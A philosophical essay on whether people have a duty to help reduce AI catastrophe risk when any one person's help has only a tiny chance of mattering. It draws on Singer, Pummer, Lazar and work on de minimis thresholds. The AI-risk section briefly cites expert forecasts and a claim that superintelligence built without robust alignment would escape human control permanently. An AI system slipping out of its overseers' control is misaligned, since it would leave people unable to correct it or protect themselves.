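# Duties to rescue when help is only a small chance: what beneficence asks of people who could reduce AI risk

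## Rescue, beneficence and the case of AI risk

Most moral traditions hold that people owe some help to strangers. Philosophers usually distinguish between rescuing someone in immediate danger, which nearly everyone regards as a strict duty when it requires little sacrifice, and doing good for people over a lifetime, where each of us has more say in what we do. Both ideas developed around cases in which the help works, such as pulling a drowning child out of the water or paying for medicine that cures a patient. By contrast, someone who does or funds work to prevent an enormous catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the chance of it only very slightly, and will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens. Whether anyone can have a duty to give this kind of help depends a good deal on why we have the ordinary duties.

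### The shallow pond

The standard case comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You can wade in and pull the child out, but your clothes will get muddy. In *Child in the Pond*, Singer describes telling students a version in which you will also lose a pair of shoes and be late for work. The students dismiss these concerns. *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) traces the image back to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius, who used it to illustrate a natural human benevolence, arguing that anyone would feel alarm and compassion at the sight.

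In the 1972 article "Famine, Affluence and Morality", however, Singer used the pond case to support a general principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. This principle heads the summary in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Donations could save people who would otherwise die of poverty, so Singer argued that those who can afford to donate are in much the same position as the person at the pond.

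The principle applies far beyond the pond case. It makes no allowance for how far away the victim is, how many other people could help, or how much you have already given. Under it, someone who has given away half their savings must keep giving until the next donation would mean sacrificing something comparable to what it prevents. Many philosophers agree about the pond but reject these further demands. They still accept a duty of easy rescue, which is a duty to save someone from serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice.

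The principle also has a gap that matters a great deal for AI. Singer wrote of bad things that it is "in our power to prevent", and at the pond, wading in works. The principle, as worded, leaves it unclear what you would owe if the water were deep and murky and you had one chance in a thousand of finding the child. As a utilitarian, Singer can readily fill the gap by multiplying the value of a life by the chance of saving it, but people who think about duty in other ways need a different answer.

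### Strict duties, loose duties and permission to do less

The duty of beneficence is the general duty to help others, whether or not they are in an emergency. It covers giving to charity, visiting a lonely neighbour, and choosing work that does some good. A person who never did anything like this would be failing morally, though it might be impossible to identify a particular occasion on which they failed.

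That difficulty reflects an old distinction, associated mainly with Immanuel Kant. A perfect duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, demands or forbids particular acts and leaves no choice about whether to comply on a given occasion. An imperfect duty is a duty to pursue an end, such as helping others, and it leaves some choice about when, how and whom to help. Beneficence is the standard example of an imperfect duty. Easy rescue is also a duty to help, but it behaves much more like a perfect duty. You cannot walk past the child in the pond on the grounds that you rescued a different child last week or plan to make a donation this evening. Philosophers disagree about how much choice an imperfect duty leaves, and they disagree more sharply as the stakes rise.

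Some moral theories leave no room for such choice. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, hold in the simplest version of their view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Non-consequentialists deny this. They believe in constraints, which forbid certain ways of bringing about good results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. They also usually believe in permissions, which allow people to do less good than they could. *Theron Pummer's book—The Rules of Rescue—is officially out*, from the University of St Andrews, summarises one such position, on which people have significant permissions not to spend their lives helping and face robust constraints against helping by means of harming, lying or stealing.

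Constraints and permissions both bear on AI risk. A constraint would make it wrong to defraud investors to pay for safety research, even if the research had excellent prospects. A permission, if there is one here, would allow a gifted programmer to keep writing software for orchestras instead of working on AI safety. The programmer's case is harder than the fraud case because the programmer harms nobody.

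### Requiring reasons and permitting reasons

Theron Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) describes such permissions by distinguishing two kinds of moral reason. Requiring reasons count toward an act being morally required, while permitting reasons count only toward its being permissible. Philosophers often call the resulting freedom a prerogative.

Pummer introduces the distinction between requiring and permitting reasons with two cases. In Costless Rescue, a stranger is about to die and you can save them without sacrificing anything. In Costly Rescue, you can save the stranger only by making a large sacrifice, say, losing a leg. Almost everyone judges that you must save the stranger in the first case and that you may decline in the second. The stranger's need generates the same requiring reason in both cases, but in Costly Rescue the sacrifice you would have to make also generates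 a permitting reason.

Weighing the leg against the life on a single scale gives the wrong answer about people who choose to make the sacrifice. If both are requiring reasons, and the stranger's life has a strength of 10 and your leg a strength of 15, the leg outweighs the life and saving the stranger is wrong. But someone who gives up a leg for a stranger has done something admirable. Making the two strengths equal doesn't solve the problem, because you would be free to choose only while they were exactly tied. If the sacrifice were even slightly smaller, the rescue would become a duty.

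Permitting reasons avoid this. Call the two acts *save* and *decline*. Write R for the strength of the requiring reasons in favour of an act, and P for the strength of the permitting reasons in favour of it. On a simple version of the framework, which assumes that strengths add up, declining is wrong when

R(*save*) > R(*decline*) + P(*decline*)

and the same test, with the acts swapped, settles whether saving is wrong. In Costless Rescue the left side is 10 and the right side is 0, so declining is wrong. In Costly Rescue the right side rises to 15, so declining is permissible. Saving is permissible as well, because the leg adds nothing to R(*decline*) and so there is no requirement for the rescuer to defy. If the cost fell from 15 to 14, you would still have the choice. The pond fits too: muddy clothes do give you a permitting reason, but a feeble one, perhaps 0.1 against 10.

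In Pummer's account, permitting reasons can come from considerations of autonomy as well as from cost, and what a person has already given up over a lifetime of helping can strengthen them. Pummer uses this framework to defend effective altruism, the movement that urges people to use their time and money to help others as much as possible, without relying on a controversial moral theory. Thomas Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that Pummer can avoid controversy so easily. That is a fair warning about Pummer's conclusions, but his vocabulary is less partisan. Someone who thinks almost nobody has to do anything about AI can use it to say that the requiring reasons are weak or that the permitting reasons are strong.

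### Why people take AI catastrophe seriously

These arguments apply to AI only if the danger is real. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and at 2% if progress is slow. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They saw "a real risk" of AI development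 running ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In September Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and had just joined its board, said he expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

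### Two probabilities

All of these statements concern the probability of a catastrophe. A duty to help prevent it depends at least as much on how much one person's effort would change that probability. This change is the difference-making probability, *p* − *q*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if you do nothing and *q* is the chance if you help.

The difference-making probability need not rise with *p*. If a catastrophe were certain and nobody could prevent it, *p* would be 100% and the difference-making probability would be zero. Now suppose that a laboratory accident has a 1% chance of happening, and that one technician could halve that chance by replacing a valve. The technician has a difference-making probability of half a percentage point, which is millions of times what most people could hope for with AI. A high *p* does leave more room for improvement, since nobody can lower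 a 2% risk by more than two points, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular person can lower the risk.

The argument "There is a 10% chance that AI kills us, so you ought to work on it" is missing a premise about what your work would achieve. The expert panel's figures are easy to misread in the same way. The gap between 10% and 2% is the difference between a future with rapid progress and one with slow progress. No donor can choose between those futures, so the gap doesn't measure what a donation would achieve.

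There is some rough evidence about the first probability. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives a median answer of 5% to most of the survey's questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% to one of them. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%, which makes it hard to argue that the results reflect alarmed researchers being keener to reply. AI Impacts itself warns against treating the forecasts as highly reliable. Individual estimates can be higher, and they tend to be about systems that do not exist yet. For example, Common Dreams reported in 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% while calling the risk from present models low.

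Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of nearly 4,000 other researchers and concludes that most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalyptic scenarios. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can spend the week worrying about misinformation and still, when asked, put the chance of extinction at 5%. A duty to help depends more on that estimate than on what researchers worry about most.

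The second probability is much harder to estimate. You would need to know what a given project will discover, whether an AI company will adopt the discovery, whether someone else would have made it anyway, and whether it will matter. Surveys of opinion about *p* can't provide this information. So the figures in the following example are invented to make the moral question precise, and they should not guide anyone's donations.

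### One sum of money, three uses

You have $6,000 to give away, and you can do one of three things with it.

(A) Save one person near you, for certain.

(B) Give it to a malaria charity, where it will save two people on average.

(C) Fund AI safety work that lowers by one in a billion the chance of a catastrophe killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive.

The usual way to compare them is by expected lives saved, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability that they are lost. For C, that is 8 billion × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives. In a career version, you devote your working life to AI safety and lower the chance of the same catastrophe by one in a million, which gives 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

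| Option | What you give | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person near you | $6,000 | certain | 1 |
| B: malaria charity | $6,000 | high | 2 |
| C: AI safety donation | $6,000 | one in a billion | 8 |
| AI safety career | a working life | one in a million | 8,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, your donation would lower it to 9.9999999%, and a career would lower it to 9.9999%. If every further $6,000 did as much as the first, $6 billion would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and so would a thousand careers. A reader who finds this assumption too hopeful can divide the effects by ten or a hundred and see which arguments still hold. The example counts only people alive now. Including future generations would make C look far better, but it would raise a separate dispute about what we owe to people who may never exist.

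Option B is more like A than the averages suggest. Nobody can say which children the charity will save, or how many. But if the deaths it prevents occur independently of one another, as may be roughly true of malaria deaths, an average of two lives saved leaves only about a 14% chance of saving no one. With C, that chance is 999,999,999 in a billion. By expected lives saved, C still scores four times higher than B, even though it will almost certainly save no one.

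In Pummer's terms, many people have a permitting reason to keep the $6,000, because losing it would be a serious loss to them. That loss gives them no reason to pick A over C, because both cost the same. Someone who thinks it permissible, or even better, to choose A has to appeal to something else, such as a tie to the person nearby, the certainty of the help, or the thought that one death is a greater loss to the person who dies than a one-in-a-billion risk is to anybody. A defender of C will reply that requiring reasons grow in proportion to the expected number of lives saved, so the requiring reason to choose C is eight times as strong as the one to choose A. Non-consequentialists can deny this, but they then need to explain how the strength of a requiring reason does depend on probability.

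The sacrifice is no smaller when the chance of success is low. Someone who chooses C will certainly lose $6,000, and someone who chooses the career will spend decades on it whether or not the work makes a difference.

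## How probability changes the cost a rescuer must bear

Suppose a stranger lies unconscious under a collapsed wall and will die unless you dig. Digging takes an hour and ruins your coat. If it is sure to save the stranger, you must dig. Now suppose only the chance of success falls, to a half, then to one in a thousand, then to one in a billion. At some point, most people would say you may walk on.

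Where that happens depends on how risk affects the duty. The duty might depend on whether digging would in fact work, whatever the odds. It might apply only once the chance of success is high enough. Or the reason to dig might weaken steadily as the chance falls.

### Duties that depend on the facts

On a fact-relative account, you must dig if digging would save the stranger and need not if it wouldn't, whatever the odds. This fits some of what people say afterwards. Someone who walked away from a seemingly hopeless case and later learned that the stranger would have lived might well say "I should have dug."

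The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the philosopher Frank Jackson's classic case against relying on this standard alone. A doctor, Jill, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Judged by the facts, the best choice is whichever of B and C is the cure, yet Jill plainly ought to prescribe A. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of zero.

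The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, points out that somebody in the world will die in the next five minutes whom you could save with a phone call, with almost no effort. On the fact-relative account, you are breaching a duty of easy rescue right now, and you were breaching one five minutes ago. Lazar denies that you have any such duty, because you have no way to know whom to call. But he thinks that if you kill someone in an accident you could not have foreseen, you have still breached a duty not to harm them, though you may be fully excused.

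So there may be a sense of "ought" in which the person who walked away ought to have dug. But a rescuer has to choose before knowing the outcome, and needs a standard based on the evidence. This matters even more for someone funding AI safety, who may never learn whether the gift made a difference.

Under an evidence-based standard, pessimism alone doesn't excuse someone from helping. If you assume the stranger is dead without checking for a pulse, you are to blame for your low estimate. Lazar suggests that the relevant probabilities are those you would have after doing the morally appropriate amount of research, but admits that this may be circular, because deciding how much research is appropriate requires a moral view.

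### Duties that switch on above a threshold

Perhaps you must dig whenever the chance of success is at least some threshold *t*, say 1%, and need not dig when it is lower. Philosophers have mostly discussed such thresholds for constraints, asking how much risk of killing an innocent person an act may carry. A constraint must allow some risk, because even driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian, but it would forbid almost nothing if it applied only when death was certain. A threshold avoids both extremes, and it would do the same for rescue, where a duty that required certain success would hardly ever apply.

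Any particular probability threshold looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney asks how an act with a 0.27 probability of breaking a promise could be perfectly fine when one with a 0.28 probability is strictly forbidden. He has an answer, at least for absolute duties. Imagine that you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather go to a big game. Keeping an absolutely binding promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any disappointment. If the probability that you promised is at least one half, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Painting is then the better gamble whatever your attitude to risk. If the probability is below one half, neither option beats the other in this way. The threshold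 of one half therefore follows from the structure of the problem.

This argument doesn't apply well to rescue because it depends on a duty that outranks every personal interest, and a large enough cost to the rescuer overrides the duty to save strangers. A threshold of one half would also let you walk past someone you had a 40% chance of saving by digging for an hour.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a second difficulty with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting. Your moral theory lets you kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others innocently, and you don't know which these skiers are. Suppose the risk of killing an innocent person must stay below 10%, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being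 innocent. You may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so apparently you may not shoot both. If you judge each shot separately, you may shoot both skiers with two bullets, but a marksman who could hit both with a single bullet may not, because that one shot carries the full 11.6% risk.

Ronen Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that a constraint protects individuals, so only the risk to each person matters. On their view, each skier's 6% risk of wrongful death is acceptable, however many bullets you use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to this reply. Michael Huemer, and Jackson and Smith in a later paper, pointed out that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. Huemer added that the reply implies we should expose many people to risks just under the threshold, even if this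 made it certain that someone would suffer serious harm, rather than expose one person to a risk just over it.

The objection about repeated risks to one person is especially troublesome for a probability threshold in rescue cases. Suppose the wall has ten gaps, and reaching into each takes a minute and has an independent 0.5% chance of freeing the stranger. With a threshold of 1%, no single attempt is a duty, so you can turn down each in turn. Yet all ten together have about a 4.9% chance of success. If a machine could make all ten attempts at once and took you ten minutes to run, you would have to run it, even though the effort and the chance of success are the same as before. Only one person needs help, so considering each individual separately doesn't solve the problem.

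A defender of thresholds could apply the threshold to the ten attempts as a group. That seems right for this wall, but we would still need to know which acts belong together, such as whether attempts a week apart count as one group. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, faces a similar problem in a proposal for giving AI systems absolute constraints. Barrington rounds the expected seriousness of a violation rather than rounding small probabilities down to zero, so a small risk of killing a billion people counts for more than the same risk of killing one. Someone could still split a forbidden risk into many tiny ones, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. A threshold for rescue could also take into account the chances a rescuer has already passed up, but it would then work much like simply adding up the chances.

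### Reasons that shrink with the chance

On the proportional account, which Lazar calls linear discounting, the chances do add up, because a reason counts in proportion to the probability that it applies. If the certain rescue of a stranger gives you a requiring reason of strength 10, an even chance gives you one of strength 5, and a one-in-a-thousand chance gives you one of strength 0.01. Each gap in the wall gives you a small reason to reach in, and together the gaps give you a reason about ten times as strong.

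The burden on you stays the same as the chance of helping falls, so at some point it becomes enough to make declining permissible. This explains why it seems that you may eventually walk on, without treating any particular probability as special. You reach that point while the chance is still fairly high if digging would break your back, but only when it is very low if you just have to shout.

Multiplying by probabilities may seem to assume consequentialism. The most familiar argument for doing so is that people who maximise expected value do best in the long run, and Lazar agrees that this argument won't help someone who believes in constraints and permissions. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne argued instead that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. Lazar regards this as "table-thumping" and offers a different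 defence. If a risky choice seems to call for a departure from proportionality, he argues, we can reach the same verdict by changing how much we think is at stake, and we should do that unless the reason for the departure has to do with evidence.

Proportional reasons also allow a rescuer to do less than the best. Under a rule Lazar calls COST, an act is permissible if every act with better expected results would impose unreasonable expected costs on the agent. So a rescuer can accept that digging has better expected results and still be permitted not to dig.

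The hardest cases for proportionality involve certainty and hope. Suppose you could raise a stranger's chance of survival from 99% to 100%, or from zero to 1%. The proportional account treats these improvements as equally important, but some people would care more about making the rescue certain, and others about giving a chance to someone who had none. Lazar could reply that peace of mind and hope are goods in themselves and so count as part of what is at stake. That is plausible for a patient lying awake before an operation, but it helps much less with our stranger, who is unconscious and will never know the odds. Here I think a defender of the proportional account should accept that the two improvements matter equally, because each raises the same person's chance of living by one percentage point.

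### A multiplier for sacrifice

Proportionality describes how quickly the reason to help weakens, but not how much you have to give up. Pummer needs to address this too, because he argues in *The Rules of Rescue* that donating to distant strangers is morally more like rescuing nearby strangers than most of us realise. A donation is often less certain to help than wading into a pond, so Chapter 5 takes up uncertainty. On Pummer's multiplier view, you may decline to help unless the benefit is at least M times the cost to you. A multiplier of 1 would count your interests and the stranger's equally, and a larger one gives you more room to favour your own.

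Let B be the harm that a successful rescue would prevent, and *p* the chance that your help makes the difference. The expected help is *p*B. You must help at a cost of *c* if *p*B is at least M × *c*, so the largest cost you must bear is

*c* = *p*B/M

Suppose M is 100 and the stranger would lose 40 years of good life by dying. We can then measure your sacrifice in time too, as the loss of that much good life or something equally bad.

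| Chance of saving the stranger | Largest cost you must bear |
|---|---|
| Certain | about 146 days |
| One in ten | about 15 days |
| One in a thousand | about 3.5 hours |
| One in a million | about 13 seconds |
| One in a billion | about a hundredth of a second |

If the chance of saving someone is one in a thousand, you probably still have a duty to dig for an hour and ruin your coat, but at one in a million you don't. If $100 would compensate you for losing a day, then you can be required to spend about a thousandth of a cent on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one stranger. The $6,000 donation to AI safety gives each of 8 billion people a chance of that size, and whether those chances can be added together is a separate question.

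These figures depend heavily on M, which nobody has measured. With a multiplier of 1,000, even a certain rescue would require only about 15 days. You can test a proposed value by converting the cost into a risk of death. If you also have 40 good years ahead of you, you lose 146 days in expectation by taking a 1% chance of death. So a multiplier of 100 implies that you must accept a 1% risk of dying to save a stranger for certain. Many people would call that heroic, and they should prefer a larger multiplier. Whatever value they choose, if the chance of success falls by a factor of 1,000, the cost they must bear falls by the same factor.

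### Whether there is a limit

With one stranger to save, the multiplier view requires at most 146 days. But the formula has no built-in upper limit. If you could save 100 strangers for certain, each with 40 years to lose, and we add their losses together, *c* is 40 years, so someone with 40 years left would have a duty to die for them. Many non-consequentialists think this kind of sacrifice is morally optional.

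The rival view sets an absolute limit on required sacrifice, beyond which you may refuse to help however much good you would do. This rules out a duty to die for strangers, but it creates a strange jump at the limit. Pummer's figures of 360 and 370 days of pain show this if the limit is 365 days. You might have to endure 360 days to save a thousand people, but could refuse to endure 370 days to save a billion. It is hard to believe that ten more days, after almost a year of pain, could matter more than all those additional lives. The multiplier view has no such jump. If M is 100, you must endure 360 days of pain only if the help is worth at least 36,000 days, and 370 days only if it is worth at least 37,000.

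A compromise is to let the multiplier rise with the sacrifice. It might be 100 for the loss of a few weeks and many thousands for the loss of a leg, so each further loss requires a greater benefit to justify demanding it. This makes extreme sacrifices very hard to require without letting a single extra day decide whether there is a duty. But if the multiplier rises without bound as the sacrifice approaches some maximum, there is again a limit on what can be required, and just below that limit a slightly greater sacrifice will again rule out a duty to provide an enormous benefit.

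Anyone who keeps a limit must also say how it applies to risks the rescuer runs. Pulling a child out of the road carries some chance of being killed, and death exceeds any limit worth having. If the limit applied to the worst possible outcome for the rescuer, it would cancel most ordinary duties of rescue. It makes more sense to apply it to expected cost, as Lazar's rule does. But then the limit no longer guarantees that nobody will die doing their duty, because some of the people who rightly run into the road will be hit.

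## Whether a probability can be too small to matter

On the multiplier view, you are still required to give up something for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a stranger, though only about a hundredth of a second of your time. A simpler view is that you are not required to give up anything for a chance that small. A de minimis threshold is a probability below which you may ignore a possible outcome when deciding what to do. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. People already ignore many possibilities when making decisions. Hardly anyone deciding whether to drive out for milk considers that the trip might kill somebody.

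### Thresholds in regulation

US regulators routinely use such thresholds, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) lists many of them. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter limits on an industry's emissions of a carcinogen if they add more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same figure to some food additives, but for a consumer at the 90th percentile. The workplace safety regulator does not regulate a carcinogen if a whole career of exposure adds substantially less than one in a thousand to workers' cancer risk. Engineers often design levees to hold back a flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, and disregard larger floods.

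Such different numbers look more like administrative conveniences than a moral boundary. Adler thinks convenience is their best defence, since a cut-off may help officials who have limited time and can't consider everything. But he argues that an official with unlimited powers of reasoning who conscientiously followed the correct moral theory would have no use for a cut-off, whether that theory was consequentialist or based on rights.

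Adler explains that regulators usually apply these thresholds to the risk a toxin adds rather than to a person's total risk of cancer. Similarly, you could be excused from helping with AI only if the threshold applies to the probability that your help makes a difference, because the probability of the catastrophe itself is above any sensible threshold. You could then believe both that AI is among the gravest dangers people face and that the chance of your own donation making a difference is too small to count.

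### The case for a threshold

Without a threshold below which probabilities are ignored, the multiplier view can require any sacrifice for a tiny chance of helping, as long as the possible benefit is large enough. Suppose the multiplier is 100 and you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million billion people. If we add up their losses, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so you would have to give up ten lifetimes if you had them.

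Mathematicians have known a version of this problem since the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each extra flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected winnings. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, and it seems you should pay any price to play a game that will probably earn you a few dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that the French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that we disregard any probability of 1/10,000 or less. He observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about 1/10,000 according to the mortality tables of the time. Under Buffon's rule, only the first 13 flips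 count, so the game is worth about $13.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws a similar lesson from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If you always maximise expected value, you should hand over the wallet when the promised reward is large enough, however little you believe the stranger. In some situations like this, people who follow that rule will very probably and needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Monton concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

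A non-consequentialist can also resist the mugger by limiting how much morality can require anyone to give up. That would protect your life savings, but the mugger could still take anything up to the limit. The AI donation is less like a mugging because no one can raise the stakes to make up for a smaller chance. Counting only people now alive, at most about 8 billion lives are at stake, so any chance below one in 8 billion saves less than one life in expectation.

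Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) gives a reason for thresholds that doesn't depend on mugging cases. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. But no practical rule can demand infinite precision, just as a carpenter told to cut a one-metre plank doesn't have to get the length right to the atom. So for each decision there must be some probability slightly above zero below which we may also ignore outcomes. This threshold can differ between decisions, which is meant to stop anyone from ignoring half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

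The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this argument only makes it permissible to ignore small probabilities, so someone who pays a fortune to play the St Petersburg game has still done nothing irrational. That objection matters less for duties to help, because if you may ignore the chance that your help will work, you are free not to help. But a reluctant donor can't tell from the argument which probabilities are small enough to ignore. They might include one in a billion, or nothing more likely than one in a trillion trillion.

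Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities leads to odd choices near it. Suppose you can certainly save a thousand people, and someone offers you a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of people you might save by a thousand and reduces your chance of saving them by one hundredth of its current value. Each seems worth accepting. But with a threshold of one in a million, you must refuse the 1,375th swap, which takes the chance just below the threshold, after accepting the 1,374th on the same terms. If you accept them all, you end up with a chance of less than one in a billion of saving anyone. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory must either reject some such swap (timidity), favour minuscule chances of enormous benefits (recklessness), or deny that if one option is better than a second and the second better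 than a third, the first is better than the third. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise ways of ignoring small probabilities either become as fanatical as the view they were supposed to replace or produce circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

These puzzles count against a threshold, whether or not it gives the right answers about ordinary risks. They don't show that thresholds are worse than the alternatives, since recklessness is unattractive too.

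### Small risks that add up to a death

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that ignoring very small risks often gives the wrong answers. They first show that no single threshold can work for every population, so a sensible one must depend on how many people bear the risk. Ignoring a one-in-10,000 risk of death might seem tolerable in a population of a hundred, where it would probably kill nobody. But in an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people, even a one-in-a-trillion risk would kill about 100 million.

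Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on which people are counted. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, and a thousand towns, each with 10,000 residents, are deciding whether to allow it. In any one town, the chance that anyone will die is only about 1%. If that is small enough to ignore, every council can ignore it. But the towns have 10 million residents in total, so if they all allow the chemical, about ten people can be expected to die, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly one in 22,000.

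The obvious solution is to apply the threshold to the whole population, but the regulator then has to include everyone the chemical will ever affect and consider the other chemicals people are likely to introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary decision-makers, with limited information and reasoning ability, can't do this. The extra work also removes the rule's main attraction, which was to spare people from thinking about tiny risks. So the threshold either allows people to ignore a certain death or is too hard to use.

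Under the proportional account, each council can weigh its own hundredth of an expected death against what the chemical is worth to the town. A defender of thresholds might reply that any good decision about risk requires an impossible amount of information, but this one requires much less. The hundredths add up to ten deaths across the country whether or not anyone calculates the total, but a threshold treats each of them as zero.

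This argument doesn't apply so neatly to AI safety. Somebody in the towns is almost sure to die because the risks there are independent. The $6,000 donation also gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of being saved, but it would save all of them or none. Somebody who ignores those chances is not ignoring a death that the donation would almost certainly have prevented. The argument is as strong here only if we add together what many donors do, and whether a donor should think that way is a separate question.

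### When safety is free

Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection is to rules that let people ignore small risks completely. In their example, options A and B have the same result in two possible states of the world, but B is worse in a third, very improbable state. A rule that ignores the third state gives no reason to choose A over B.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
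| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A dominates B because it is better in state 3 and just as good in the others. But if you ignore state 3 because its probability falls below the threshold, the options look equally good. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst ranking two paints for a playground purely by their effects on health. The paints are alike, except that one can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. It would be absurd to rank the paints equally because such a child will probably never visit.

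The simplest fix is to let the ignored outcome break ties, so that the analyst would choose the safer paint, but this works only if the paints are otherwise equal. If the safer paint costs a cent more, there is no tie to break once the cancer is ignored, and the analyst would choose the cheaper one. The rule's problem therefore extends beyond exact ties, because the rule takes no account of how little it would cost to remove the risk.

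Even a tiny chance of saving someone can give you a requiring reason to act. If you could add one in a billion to a stranger's chance of survival by leaning on a button instead of the wall beside it, you would sacrifice nothing by doing so, and it would be strange to say you had no reason to.

### Ignoring the abnormal

Two of Adler's examples seem to rule out any threshold based on probability. In one, someone plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. In the other, Adler drives a car, which he estimates has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A threshold high enough to let people ignore the risk of driving would also let them ignore the bomb, yet the player would surely have wronged you if it went off.

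*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, offers a different way to decide what we may ignore. Smith's theory sets aside outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, even if they are more probable than others we must consider. An outcome is abnormal in this sense if it would need special explanation given the evidence. If your front-door key suddenly doesn't fit, something must have happened to the key or the lock. But if ticket 4,172 wins a raffle, there is nothing special to explain, because some ticket had to win. The theory therefore lets you ignore the possibility that driving carefully to the shops will kill somebody, since that would happen only if something went wrong, but you must still consider the possibility that a randomly triggered bomb will go off, since that can happen without anything going wrong.

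Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that this version has the same problem with dominance, since the child's rare condition could be abnormal as well as improbable. They add that some abnormal diseases are cheap to treat, and that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal, as with extremely high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off. Their most serious worry is that an abnormal outcome need not be improbable, so following the theory might mean disregarding something that is quite likely to kill people.

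Martin Smith answers the dominance objection by using expected value to break ties, which leaves the extra cent unexplained. His answer about radon is better. If all you know is that most materials emit very little, a bad batch needs no special explanation, so you can't ignore the possibility. A bad batch would need one if inspectors had tested it thoroughly and passed it. Smith also denies that extreme outcomes always deserve attention. Suppose the road to one grocery shop passes close to some embassies, so driving there slightly increases your chance of hitting a diplomat's car and starting a nuclear war. Nuclear war is bad enough to dominate any calculation, but surely you may choose your shop by its prices.

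That seems right about the shops, but the worry about outcomes that are abnormal but likely remains. A chemical plant might have 1,000 well-tested valves, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year. Any particular failure would need explaining. On this theory, a failure somewhere in the plant is at least as abnormal as the least abnormal of the individual failures, so you might be allowed to ignore it too, even though its probability is about 63%.

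An AI catastrophe has some of the same features. It would be unprecedented, but that alone doesn't make it abnormal, just as low average radon levels don't show that a particular batch is safe. Thorough testing and a well-understood method for controlling the systems would give a stronger reason to call it abnormal. If Christiano is right about what happens when people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, keeping control would need explaining. Somebody who regards AI as ordinary software under competent supervision will think that losing control would need explaining. Even that person would need a good reason to ignore a catastrophe with a probability of several per cent just because explaining how it happened would take a long story.

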